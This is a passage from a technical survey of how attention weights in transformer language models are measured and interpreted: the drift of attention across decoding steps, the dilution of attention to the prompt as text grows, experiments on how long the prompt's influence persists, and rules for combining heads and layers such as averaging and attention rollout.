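This makes an average over layers hard to interpret, because it can combine layers that one row represents well with layers that it represents badly. However, the measurements in *CAKE* come from queries within the prompt, so they describe attention while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates text. Tokens with large weights also influence the variance most. A sink whose weight alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 adds 0.01 to *V*, 16 times as much as an ordinary token whose weight alternates between 0 and 0.05.

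There is evidence that rows close together tend to be alike. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionPredictor*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between the queries of neighbouring steps, where 1 means the same direction. If the next query is $q + \Delta q$, its score against a key *k* from an earlier position differs from the old score by

$$\frac{\Delta q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

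Yang and colleagues argue that the change in the query between steps, $\Delta q$, is small, so the scores and the most important tokens remain much the same. But a cosine of 0.87 between consecutive queries still allows considerable change. If the two queries have equal length, $\Delta q$ is about half as long as the query itself. Because of the softmax, raising one token's score by 2 multiplies its weight relative to the others by 7.4. Small changes can also accumulate over many steps. If the change at each step were independent of the previous ones, the cosine between queries ten steps apart would be only about 0.25. Real queries probably share a persistent component, which would keep them more similar than that.

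Yang and colleagues describe three patterns in how attention moves: a head may attend to the same tokens repeatedly, move forward by one token at each step, or return to certain tokens at regular intervals. They trained a small network on recent attention, and it forecast the next step well enough to keep the model's performance close to normal with a sixteenth of the cache. However, attention can be predictable without being constant. A head that copies a passage attends to a different word at every step, so its attention is easy to forecast from the previous step even though it may look nothing like its attention ten steps earlier.

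### Agreement on tokens and agreement on weight

Recall can be high even when the selected tokens receive little of the later attention. Suppose that at some later step one prompt token has a weight of 0.60, nine have 0.01 each, and 310 have 0.001 each. If the top ten tokens in an early row include those nine but not the one with 0.60, recall is 0.9, but the ten tokens hold only about 9% of the later weight. If they include the token with 0.60 and none of the nine, recall is 0.1, but they hold about 61% of the weight.

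The attention recovery rate, as Yang and colleagues call it, captures this difference by measuring the fraction of a step's total weight that falls on the selected tokens. It is more relevant than recall to a claim that the model "keeps looking at" an instruction, while recall is more suitable for a claim about which tokens rank highest. The recovery rate has the same weakness as the similarity score, because any selection that includes the sink will recover a large part of the weight. A study should therefore also report the rate without the sink.

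### Attention that fades and comes back

When a model writes out its reasoning, attention to a token often fades and later returns. In *LazyEviction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using school mathematics problems and harder competition problems. They counted a token as active whenever its attention weight exceeded a threshold, and recorded the longest gap between one active step and the next. For more than 90% of tokens, this gap was more than one step. In responses of up to 8,000 tokens, it was less than 175 steps for 80% of tokens. In an example they annotated, the tokens that regained attention included the problem's conditions and intermediate results that the model needed again.

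The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a token counts if its weight drops below the threshold for a single step. The paper's example threshold is 0.0001. In a text of 5,000 tokens, the average weight is 0.0002, so a weight can cross this threshold without ever being large. The lengths of the gaps are more informative. Even if most tokens return within 175 steps, a measurement at one step may fall in a gap, and the remaining fifth of the tokens can go unused for longer.

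Jana and colleagues also found that some tokens in Llama-3.1-8B received attention over long stretches of a response, with temporary dips in between. Their attention maps cover two layers and average over heads, so they don't show how common this pattern is. *QEvict* (2026) examined the same model with a 512-token prompt and a 256-token response. Groups of tokens that a simple keep-or-delete rule would have discarded remained relevant to later steps.

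Deleting tokens during a gap can lower a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues halved the cache of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had scored 74.7% on the school problems. The score fell to 66.3% with a method that ranked tokens by their attention at the current step, but only to 72.7% with one that waited for a window of steps and took each token's past gaps into account. Attention at the current step may have been a poor guide to later attention.

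Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, give a reason to be careful with that conclusion. They tested reasoning models whose caches held about a quarter of a typical response. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| What stays in the cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.939 |
| Tokens with the most attention from recent queries (SnapKV's score) | 0.703 |
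| The whole prompt, and other tokens chosen by the same score | 0.829 |
| The whole prompt, and other tokens chosen at random | 0.874 |

Protecting the prompt recovered more than half of the loss, so ranking by recent attention had undervalued prompt tokens that the model still needed. This is direct evidence that a token's current attention weight can understate its later importance. Yet among the remaining tokens, ranking by attention did worse than picking at random. Across four models and six tasks, random selection with a protected prompt performed about as well as the best alternative.

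Wang, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A reasoning model often restates the facts it is using, and each head stores its own keys and values, so a fact deleted in one place usually survives in another. Accuracy after eviction therefore shows whether the model could still access the information, not whether its attention stayed on the same tokens. The loss that Zhang and colleagues measured may likewise come partly from deleting parts of the problem statement, which the model does not reliably repeat.

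### Steps that need distant text

Steps also differ in how much they depend on earlier text at all. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Attention*, measured how much a model benefits from reading distant text, instead of how much weight it gives to that text. At each position in a reference text, they computed the next-token probabilities twice. One computation used full attention. The other limited attention to the first 4 tokens and the most recent 2,048. The benefit of full attention at position *t* is

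$$g_t = \log p_t^{\text{full}}(x_{t+1}) - \log p_t^{\text{local}}(x_{t+1})$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually comes next. Feng and colleagues then trained a small additional network to predict this benefit from the limited computation, and ranked the positions by its predictions.

In Qwen3-1.7B, using full attention at only the top 10% of positions gave a benefit of 0.144, averaged over all positions. This means that distant text made the correct next token about four times as probable, on average, at those positions. Extending full attention to the top 40% raised the benefit only to 0.150. Choosing 40% of positions at random would have yielded about 0.053, which implies a benefit of about 0.13 for full attention everywhere. The top 10% therefore accounts for the entire benefit, and distant text must have made predictions slightly worse at some other positions.

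Which steps are important depends on the task. In a test that asked for several numbers hidden in a long text, the network called for full attention mainly when the model was about to write those numbers, and seldom for introductory words or list formatting. When the model summarised a meeting, the calls were spread more evenly over the details. Overall, Qwen3-1.7B used full attention at 58% of steps on a set of mostly retrieval tests and at 80% on question answering and summaries. These rates also depend on the threshold the researchers set for a call, so they don't measure only how often full attention was needed.

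The retrieval case is the most troubling for a one-step heatmap. If an answer begins "The numbers you asked for are", the model may hardly need the distant text until it reaches the first number, and an attention row from step 1 would show the attention used in choosing "The". These results only count text as distant if it is more than 2,048 tokens back, so they do not show how the need for a nearby system prompt varies.

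### The opening word

The first generated token is an unusual one to study because it is often formulaic. Researchers ran into this problem when testing chat models with multiple-choice questions. A common shortcut was to look only at the first token's probabilities and take the most probable option letter as the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this shortcut with the answers that six models actually wrote. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, disagreement ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The models often began with a word such as "Sure", or refused to answer. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced disagreement on the survey for five of the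 six, but did not eliminate it. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that models generally scored better on MMLU when researchers judged the written answer.

These results concern probabilities, not attention, and newer models probably follow such format instructions more closely. But the reason for the mismatch also applies to attention. When a response begins with "Sure", the attention row for step 1 shows where the model attended when it chose "Sure", which need not be where it gets the answer from. In reasoning models the answer can come even further from the first step, since they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. A claim about a whole response that is based only on its beginning therefore depends on the least typical part of the response.

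The first word of a model's reasoning can have a large effect on its length, even when that word is formulaic. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). On school mathematics problems, 92% to 97% of the models' reasoning traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer, even when the researchers forced the opening word.

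The first word of a model's reasoning can affect how long the reasoning runs, even when the text right after that word stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested whether the first word matters only because it leads to different text. They took existing reasoning, replaced only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" normally ran for another 1,461 tokens, but it ran for only 419 when the first word was changed to "To". Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the change had not simply broken the model's reasoning. The effect was weaker in programming, where the continuation kept 87% to 95% of its length.

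Most of the first word's influence passed through a few later steps. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities under two openings, "First" and "Okay", at each position of the same text. The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Attention to the first word tended to be higher at these positions, but the rank correlation was only 0.32 to 0.40. Attention weight alone would therefore identify some of the important steps but miss many.

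Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first word wherever the difference in probabilities exceeded a threshold. This reduced the gap in length between the two openings by 51% to 96%. In every combination of model and dataset, it reduced the gap more than blocking attention at every third position did, although it affected fewer steps. The row for step 1 shows none of this later attention to the first word. Some of the gap remained after direct attention was blocked, and some of the first word's influence may have passed indirectly through the words in between.

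## Why attention to the prompt falls as the text grows

The total attention weight on the prompt usually falls during a long answer. The softmax lowers this total as the text grows, even if prompt tokens score as high relative to other tokens as before. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that the model is losing track of its instructions or of an image, as papers often describe it. Comparisons between decoding steps can leave out the total by rescaling each query's prompt weights to sum to 1, as Wang, Li and colleagues did.

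### Share and enrichment ratio

Suppose that a head spreads its weight evenly. With a prompt of *P* tokens and *t* generated tokens, the newest query can attend to $P+t$ positions and gives each a weight of $1/(P+t)$. The prompt's attention share is then

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

In the Paris example, the prompt's share falls from 1 at step 1, when the row covers only the prompt, to 0.5 at step 6, when five of the ten positions belong to the response. Researchers call this effect dilution.

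Most heads don't spread their weight evenly, but dilution affects them too. If each prompt token receives $\rho$ times the weight of each generated token, the prompt's share becomes $\rho P/(\rho P + t)$. The table shows this share for a prompt of 100 tokens with $\rho = 4$.

| Generated tokens | Weight per prompt token | Weight per generated token | Prompt's attention share | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
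| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 80% | 4 |
| 900 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 31% | 4 |

The enrichment ratio is the mean attention weight per token inside the prompt divided by the mean weight per token outside it. As the text grows, this ratio can stay constant while the prompt's share of total attention falls. Both measures describe the same weights correctly, but a researcher who reports the share would conclude that the prompt is becoming less important to the model, while one who reports the ratio would conclude that nothing has changed.

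The two measures are linked by a simple formula, which holds even when the weights vary within the prompt and within the response:

$$\frac{\text{share}}{1-\text{share}} = \rho \cdot \frac{P}{t}$$

In the example, the left-hand side falls from 4 to 0.44 as the response grows ninefold. In *SharpDraft*, Park, Jo and colleagues (2026) derived the logarithm of this formula for the highest-scoring tokens in a context, after finding that the top 32 tokens received less and less weight as small draft models produced longer texts. They warned that the formula alone does not show that the number of tokens caused the decline, because the content, the positions and the choice of top tokens also change. To separate these causes, a study has to report the enrichment ratio along with the share.

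The enrichment ratio can mislead too. If a head always puts 0.70 of its weight on a 100-token prompt and 0.30 on the 20 most recent tokens, its prompt share stays at 70%, but its enrichment ratio rises from 2.3 at 100 generated tokens to 21 at 900, because the response average includes more and more tokens that the head ignores. The share is therefore the better measure of how much of a head's weight goes to the prompt, while the ratio is more useful for checking whether an average prompt token still gets more weight than an average response token.

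Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, measured how the image's share of attention changes as the text grows in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reasons at length about images. Only 8 of its 32 layers use softmax attention, and these have 128 heads in total. They ran 2,144 of the model's own reasoning traces back through it and tracked four heads that pick out the relevant part of an image. The image's share fell as the text grew, with a slope of −1.09 on log-log axes. Dilution alone would give a slope of about −1 if the share were small, so the decline looks like almost pure dilution.

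The enrichment ratio also fell, with a slope of −0.43, so ten times as much text cut it to 37% of its earlier value. Together, dilution and the falling ratio would give a slope of −1.43 if the image's share of the attention weight were very small, but a larger share falls more slowly. If the image held about a quarter of the weight, for instance, the slope would be roughly −1.09. A slope near −1 therefore doesn't show that dilution is the only cause. Averaged over all 128 heads, the ratio fell much less, to about 71% for ten times as much text.

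Many reports give only the share of attention. *RAVE* (2026), for example, reports that in many layers the weight on image tokens falls during generation while the weight on the answer grows. The formula predicts this pattern for any head with a constant enrichment ratio, so the pattern cannot show whether the ratio for image tokens has fallen.

### How strongly the softmax forces the share down

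A head could in principle escape dilution by raising its scores for the prompt as the text grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, shows that this cannot continue forever if the scores have a limit. Suppose every score lies between $-B$ and $B$. The largest possible term in the softmax is then $e^{B}$, and each of the $P+t$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{-B}$. No single weight can exceed $e^{2B}/(P+t)$, so the prompt's share is at most

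$$\frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

The spread, which is the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores, can replace $2B$ in the bound because the scores affect the bound only through that gap. In the example with $\rho = 4$, the spread is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. At 900 generated tokens, the bound is 40%, and the prompt's true share of attention is 31%. At 100 generated tokens, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100%.

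Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if scores are bounded, every weight approaches zero as a text grows. They also measured the spread of scores in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, and the averages across heads were 5.7 and 5.8. A larger spread makes the bound much weaker. At 5.7, the bound for a 100-token prompt drops below 100% only after nearly 30,000 generated tokens.

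The share can fall much sooner than the bound guarantees, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which every prompt token has the highest score and every other token the lowest. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition that concerns only averages. If the enrichment ratio never exceeds some number *C*, the share is at most $CP/(CP+t)$, which eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$. The paper studied short prefixes that steer a text's tone or topic, and found that measured attention to the prefix closely followed a curve of this shape. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) makes a similar argument for images, assuming that the average generated token keeps at least some minimum attention. The head that reads only the 20 most recent tokens of the response breaks this assumption, and its share for the prompt never falls.

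The decline can also be uneven. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xiang found that attention to the prompt followed $1/t$ on average for 2,048 tokens, but swung about 30% above and below that curve. A difference between two steps might therefore reflect one of these swings instead of the trend.

### What the prompt still changes later on

A falling share of attention on the prompt does not show that the prompt matters less to the model's computation. Measuring that requires comparing two prompts, but if the model writes its own continuation of each, the continuations can differ too. For example, a model might continue one story that begins "It was raining in Paris today" and another that begins "It was snowing in Paris today". After 500 tokens, its internal vectors will differ between the two stories. Some of the difference may come from the opening sentence, but some may come from the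 later text, since one story may now be about umbrellas and the other about sledges. The vectors would differ even if the model could no longer see the prompt, because it would be reading different text.

Xiang avoids this confusion by placing the same continuation after both prompts. The continuations are passages from Wikipedia, written without regard to either prompt, and the model reads them by teacher forcing. If $h_\ell(x, c, t)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the *t*-th token of continuation *c*, following prompt *x*, the difference is

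$$\Delta_\ell(t) = h_\ell(x', c, t) - h_\ell(x, c, t)$$

Since the text after the prompt is identical, any difference must come from the prompt.

The prompts in each pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or completely, with 100 pairs of each kind. For each pair, Xiang averaged the difference over eight continuations and windows of 16 tokens, and fitted a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. When the text grows tenfold, the difference falls to a tenth if $\alpha$ is 1, which is the rate of pure dilution, and to a quarter if $\alpha$ is 0.6.

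The trained models had decay exponents of 0.74 to 0.97 in the first layer and mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper ones. Training sped up the decay. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, an open model with published training checkpoints, training raised the exponent from 0.36 to 0.66. How much the prompts differed had little effect on the rate. In the same trained layer, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word, although the unrelated pair started further apart.

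The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were short, averaging about 30 tokens before continuations of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Xiang measured the decay only in models without instruction tuning, so a chat model with a long system prompt may behave differently. The Wikipedia passages were also unrelated to the prompts, whereas an answer normally relates to its prompt. In a preliminary test, however, continuations the model wrote from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human text.

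Averaging can also make the prompt seem to fade faster than it does. If a prompt shifts the vectors in different directions for different continuations, the shifts partly cancel. Xiang prevented this by averaging the squared differences, and the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m were then 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. A smooth curve can also hide single steps where the prompt matters a great deal, as Liu and colleagues found for the first word of a reasoning trace.

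*Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison using the output probabilities of larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a poem on request. The researchers then recomputed the probability of each token, once after a reworded request and once after a prompt that asked for the poem to be rated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rating prompt changed the probabilities by 0.034 on average and the rewording by 0.010. The effect of the rating prompt roughly halved between the 10th and the 100th token, but in two of the five models, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it did not approach the effect of rewording. 100 tokens are too few to show whether it would eventually disappear.

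Even if the internal trace of a prompt fades, the prompt can still influence a model through the words the model has already written. Xiang let small models write freely and trained a simple classifier to predict the prompt from the words in a short window of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, phrasing or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m (chance is 0.5). Yet when the same text followed the different prompts, the internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single word. A model that starts in French apparently stays in French because the preceding text is French. The test used only three scenes, but it shows how a model can keep following a prompt that receives little attention.

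### Why the theorem doesn't predict these numbers

Xiang's theorem takes its name from a result in physics, according to which a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Its proof goes through the model layer by layer. The tokens of the continuation enter layer 1 with the same vectors in both runs, so layer 1 can create a difference only by reading the prompt. The bound on the share limits that difference to a multiple of $P/t$. In layer 2, a query also reads earlier tokens of the continuation, which now differ slightly between the runs. If it reads them evenly, they contribute about

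$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{j} \approx \frac{P \ln t}{t}$$

Each further layer can add another factor of $\ln t$. For a model with *L* layers, the result is

$$\lVert \Delta_L(t) \rVert \le C_L\, \frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ depends on the model but not on the text. The theorem requires bounded scores, and it requires that the vectors never come close to zero length before the model rescales them. It doesn't cover sliding-window attention, because the number of visible positions there stops growing.

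For any fixed prompt, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the trace must eventually vanish. At the lengths Xiang measured, however, the bound is far too large to be informative. Pythia-160m has 12 layers, so at 1,000 tokens the factor $(L+\ln t)^{L-1}$ is about $10^{14}$. The constant $C_L$ increases the bound further, because it grows exponentially with the spread. In layers 1 to 3 of the trained model, the typical spread was 17 to 18, and in deep layers it was at least 69. Even with a spread of 17, a 26-token prompt would need well over 600 million tokens of text before the bound became useful, whereas the model can read only 2,048.

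The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem, and Xiang treats them only as measurements. The theory fits untrained models better, whose attention is almost even. A simplified version with even attention and one adjustable number per layer closely reproduced the decay in every layer of untrained Pythia-1b.

### Direct reading and relay

The sum over earlier tokens in the proof describes relay, in which information from the prompt reaches a later token through the tokens in between. In the Paris example, the query at "of" can attend to "France" directly, or it can attend to "city", which may have picked up information about France one layer earlier. An attention share counts the weight on "city" as attention to the response, even when some of the information the head gets from that token came from the prompt.

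To measure both routes, Xiang split what each head adds to the residual stream into a part read from prompt tokens and a part read from the continuation, and compared each part between the two prompts. The table gives the results for Pythia-160m, which was trained for 143,000 steps. The relay share is the relay part of the squared difference in the last window, about 1,000 tokens after the prompt.

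| Layer | Exponent, untrained | Exponent, trained | Relay share, untrained | Relay share, step 512 | Relay share, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Layer 1 has practically no relay, because the continuation's tokens do not yet carry information from the prompt. In the deep layers of the untrained model, almost the whole remaining difference comes through relay. The direct part decays there with an exponent of about 0.68, while the relay part hardly decays, which is why an untrained model keeps a trace of its prompt for so long. Between training steps 128 and 512, relay began to lose information and the exponents in the deeper layers jumped. Attention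 sinks appeared only after step 1,000, so they cannot have started the change.

The figures for the trained model are harder to interpret because the two parts point in partly opposite directions and so partly cancel. Suppose the direct part goes from 0.50 to 0.30 and the relay part from −0.40 to −0.28. Each shrinks by less than half, but their sum shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. Similarly, in layers 6 to 11 the direct part decays with an exponent of about 0.40 and the relay part with an exponent of about 0.20, but their sum decays with an exponent of about 0.6. Some of the cancellation occurs simply because weight that leaves the prompt has to go to the continuation. Xiang considers only the sum reliable here, so the relay shares of about one half do not mean that half of the prompt's influence arrives through the relay.

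Attention weights were a poor guide to the decay of the prompt's influence for almost all of training. Raw attention to the prompt predicted the decay exponents only around steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, it missed the information arriving through relay. Later, attention sinks in the prompt took much of the weight but carried no information specific to the prompt. Weighting attention by the value vectors, an approach similar to that of Kobayashi and colleagues, did not solve the problem. A chart of the prompt's attention share over a response may therefore show the wrong rate of decline in the prompt's influence.

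### Cancelling dilution

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang changed the attention scores. When a query in the continuation can see *n* positions, the change adds

$$s \cdot \log\frac{n}{P}$$

to its score for every prompt token except the first. At full strength, $s = 1$, this multiplies each prompt token's term in the softmax by $n/P$, which makes up for the growing number of competitors. Applied to all the prompt tokens in the earlier example, it would give the prompt a share of 89% at 100 generated tokens and 82% at 900, instead of 80% and 31%. But the enrichment ratio would no longer stay at 4. It would be 8 at 100 tokens and 40 at 900, so keeping the share nearly steady means favouring each prompt token more and more strongly. Yang and colleagues worked out the limits of a correction like this for a head that would otherwise attend evenly. Below full strength the prefix's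 share still falls, only more slowly, at full strength it settles at one half, and above that it approaches 1.

At full strength, the change removed most of the decay. The decay exponents fell from 0.35–0.71 to 0.06–0.10 in the untrained Pythia-160m, and from 0.56–0.98 to 0.11–0.29 in the trained model. When Xiang adjusted the strength separately for each head, the trained model's exponents became slightly negative, meaning that the prompt's effect grew with distance.

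Boosting any part of the text might disturb a model enough to change these numbers. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to a stretch of equal length at the start of the continuation. The table compares the two boosts in the trained model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.

| Strength *s* | Layer 6 exponent, prompt boost | Layer 6 exponent, placebo | Layer 11 exponent, prompt boost | Layer 11 exponent, placebo | Perplexity, prompt boost | Perplexity, placebo |
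|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.59 | +7.1% | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

The prompt boost had a larger effect than the placebo at every strength, so general disturbance does not explain the whole effect. But the placebo also lowered the exponent by 0.22 at full strength in layer 6, about half as much as the prompt boost did. Xiang attributes this to relay, since the first tokens after the prompt have already absorbed information from it. Perplexity also rises steeply with strength. The increase is small at half strength, but the version adjusted for each head raised perplexity by 140% or more, which makes it doubtful that results from the altered model show how the original works.

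Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the decay. The test does not quite establish this, because a boost that grows with the text would offset any gradual loss of attention to the prompt, whatever its cause. It would also hide the loss if heads came to favour the prompt less, as the four heads in Qwen3.5-4B did with the image. The evidence for dilution is strongest in untrained models, where nearly even attention is enough to produce the decay.

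Extra attention to the prompt can also change what a model writes. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the proportion of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the proportion rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so the benefit came from the extra attention to the instruction and not from matching the boost to the length of the text. In the larger model, the proportion of answers whose second half discussed the instruction itself also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

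Restoring the lost attention barely changed the image model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues added a similar length-dependent boost for image tokens in the four heads they had studied, strong enough to offset dilution. Accuracy on questions about small details was 74.2% with the boost and 74.1% without it. As the reasoning went on, the share of these heads' image attention that fell on the relevant region had dropped from 0.53 to 0.40. The boost raised the scores of all image tokens equally, so it could increase total attention to the image but could not reverse this drop.

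## Ways of combining heads and layers into one score

In Qwen3.5-4B, the enrichment ratio for an image fell at a different rate when the researchers measured four chosen heads than when they averaged all 128. Any rule for combining attention weights from many heads and layers into one score involves a choice like this, and the choice can reverse a conclusion.

Suppose a researcher compares a model's attention to an instruction under two conditions, A and B. For simplicity, the model has two layers with one head each.

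| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in layer 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Weight in layer 2, the last | 0.05 | 0.10 | B |
| Mean of the two | 0.325 | 0.300 | A |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.05 | B |

Attention in the last layer is twice as high under B as under A, but the mean across layers is higher under A. The mean depends on differences, and the drop of 0.10 in layer 1 from A to B outweighs the rise of 0.05 in layer 2. The product is higher under B because it depends on ratios, and the doubling in layer 2 outweighs the loss of a sixth in layer 1. If the model followed the instruction under A and ignored it under B, the researcher could use the mean to report that attention had fallen slightly, or the last layer to report that it had doubled.

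### Means, maxima and thresholds

At a fixed decoding step, let $a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ be the weight that head *h* of layer *ℓ* gives to position *j*, in a model with *L* layers of *H* heads. The simplest rules are these:

| Rule | Score of position *j* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One head | $a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ | How much does this head read from *j*? |
| Last layer | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_j^{(L,h)}$ | How much do the final heads read from *j*, on average? |
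| Mean | $\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ | How much does an average head read from *j*? |
| Maximum | $\max_{\ell,h} a_j^{(\ell,h)}$ | Does any head read heavily from *j*? |
| Top-p membership | $\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}[\,j \in S_p^{(\ell,h)}]$ | In what fraction of heads is *j* among the main tokens? |

In the last row, $S_p^{(\ell,h)}$ is the smallest set of positions whose weights in that head add up to at least *p*, for example 0.9. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if *j* is in the set and 0 otherwise.

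The mean across heads can hide a specialised head completely. If one of a model's 1,024 heads puts 0.9 of its weight on a single word and the others put none on it, the word's mean weight is about 0.0009. The average token in a 1,000-token text has a weight of 0.001, so a heatmap would show this word as slightly less important than average.

Taking the maximum would find the word, but it also gives high scores to some tokens regardless of their meaning. These include attention sinks and the previous token, which some heads always attend to. The scores no longer sum to 1, and they tend to rise with the number of heads, which makes models of different sizes hard to compare.

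Top-p membership depends heavily on how concentrated each head is. With *p* = 0.9, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens has 900 main tokens, while a head that puts 0.92 of its weight on a sink has only one. Such differences are common. *ProxyAttn* (2025), which presents a method for speeding up attention on long texts, reports that heads differ in how concentrated they are, but that largely the same tokens matter across heads. Outside the first layer, the top 1,024 tokens of one head usually held most of the weight in other heads too. A ranking by the mean therefore summarizes most of the attention in a long text fairly well, though 1,024 tokens is a large selection and a shared sink would increase the overlap.

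Averaging over all heads also removes much of what distinguishes one model from another. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector the head writes from that position, then averaged over all heads and query positions in a document. They did this for 67 open models and removed the general effect of position. Each model's token scores then had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the other models' consensus on the same document, compared with 0.02 for the consensus on a different document.

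The distribution of attention over heads showed the reverse pattern. When heads were grouped by depth, this distribution was almost identical in two halves of the documents for any one model (0.99), but much less similar between models of different architectures (0.37). Two models that respond differently to the same prompt may therefore produce nearly the same fully averaged heatmap. Their maps from a single decoding step could differ more, since these scores average over every query position.

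The average carries information about influence. Maiorca and colleagues estimated how strongly Qwen2.5-0.5B's outputs respond to small changes in each input token. Across 85 documents, this sensitivity had a mean correlation of 0.635 with their averaged scores, or 0.534 when they left out the vector lengths. But the sensitivities of Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention mechanism, matched the attention averages of other models about as well as a transformer's did. The correlation seems to arise largely because some words matter more than others to any good language model, so it is weak evidence that the average shows how a particular model reached its output.

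Many studies avoid the full average by choosing heads first or by learning a weight for each head. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) ranked heads by their attention to the letters a model had to count and kept the smallest set that held at least 90% of that attention. These heads were chosen because they attend to the letters, so their average cannot show that the model as a whole attends to them. The paper lowers the risk of selecting on noise by choosing heads on one part of the data and measuring them on another. It also plots the average over all heads in the five layers it recorded.

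When layers contribute different numbers of heads, the mean over all heads can differ from the mean of the layer averages. If nine chosen heads in one layer each have a share of 0.10 and the only chosen head in another has 0.50, the mean over heads is 0.14, but the mean of the two layer averages is 0.30. *Counting on Thinking* pools the heads, which would give 0.14 in this example.

### Rollout and flow

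None of these rules accounts for information that passes through an intermediate token, as when information about "France" reaches "of" through "city". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to count such indirect paths.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from a given position. Let $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix of layer *ℓ*, averaged over heads, with one row per query position. The residual stream also carries each position's own content forward, so Abnar and Zuidema average the matrix with the identity matrix $I$ before multiplying through the layers:

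$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

Take three tokens and two layers with the same attention matrix:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the upper layer, token 3 takes 0.4 from position 2 and 0.6 from its own position. Those positions are already mixtures from the layer below, so the result is

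$$0.4 \times (0.25,\ 0.75,\ 0) + 0.6 \times (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.6) = (0.10,\ 0.54,\ 0.36)$$

Token 3 never attends to token 1, so the mean over the two layers gives token 1 a score of zero. Rollout gives it 0.10, because token 3 attends in the second layer to token 2, which attended to token 1 in the first.

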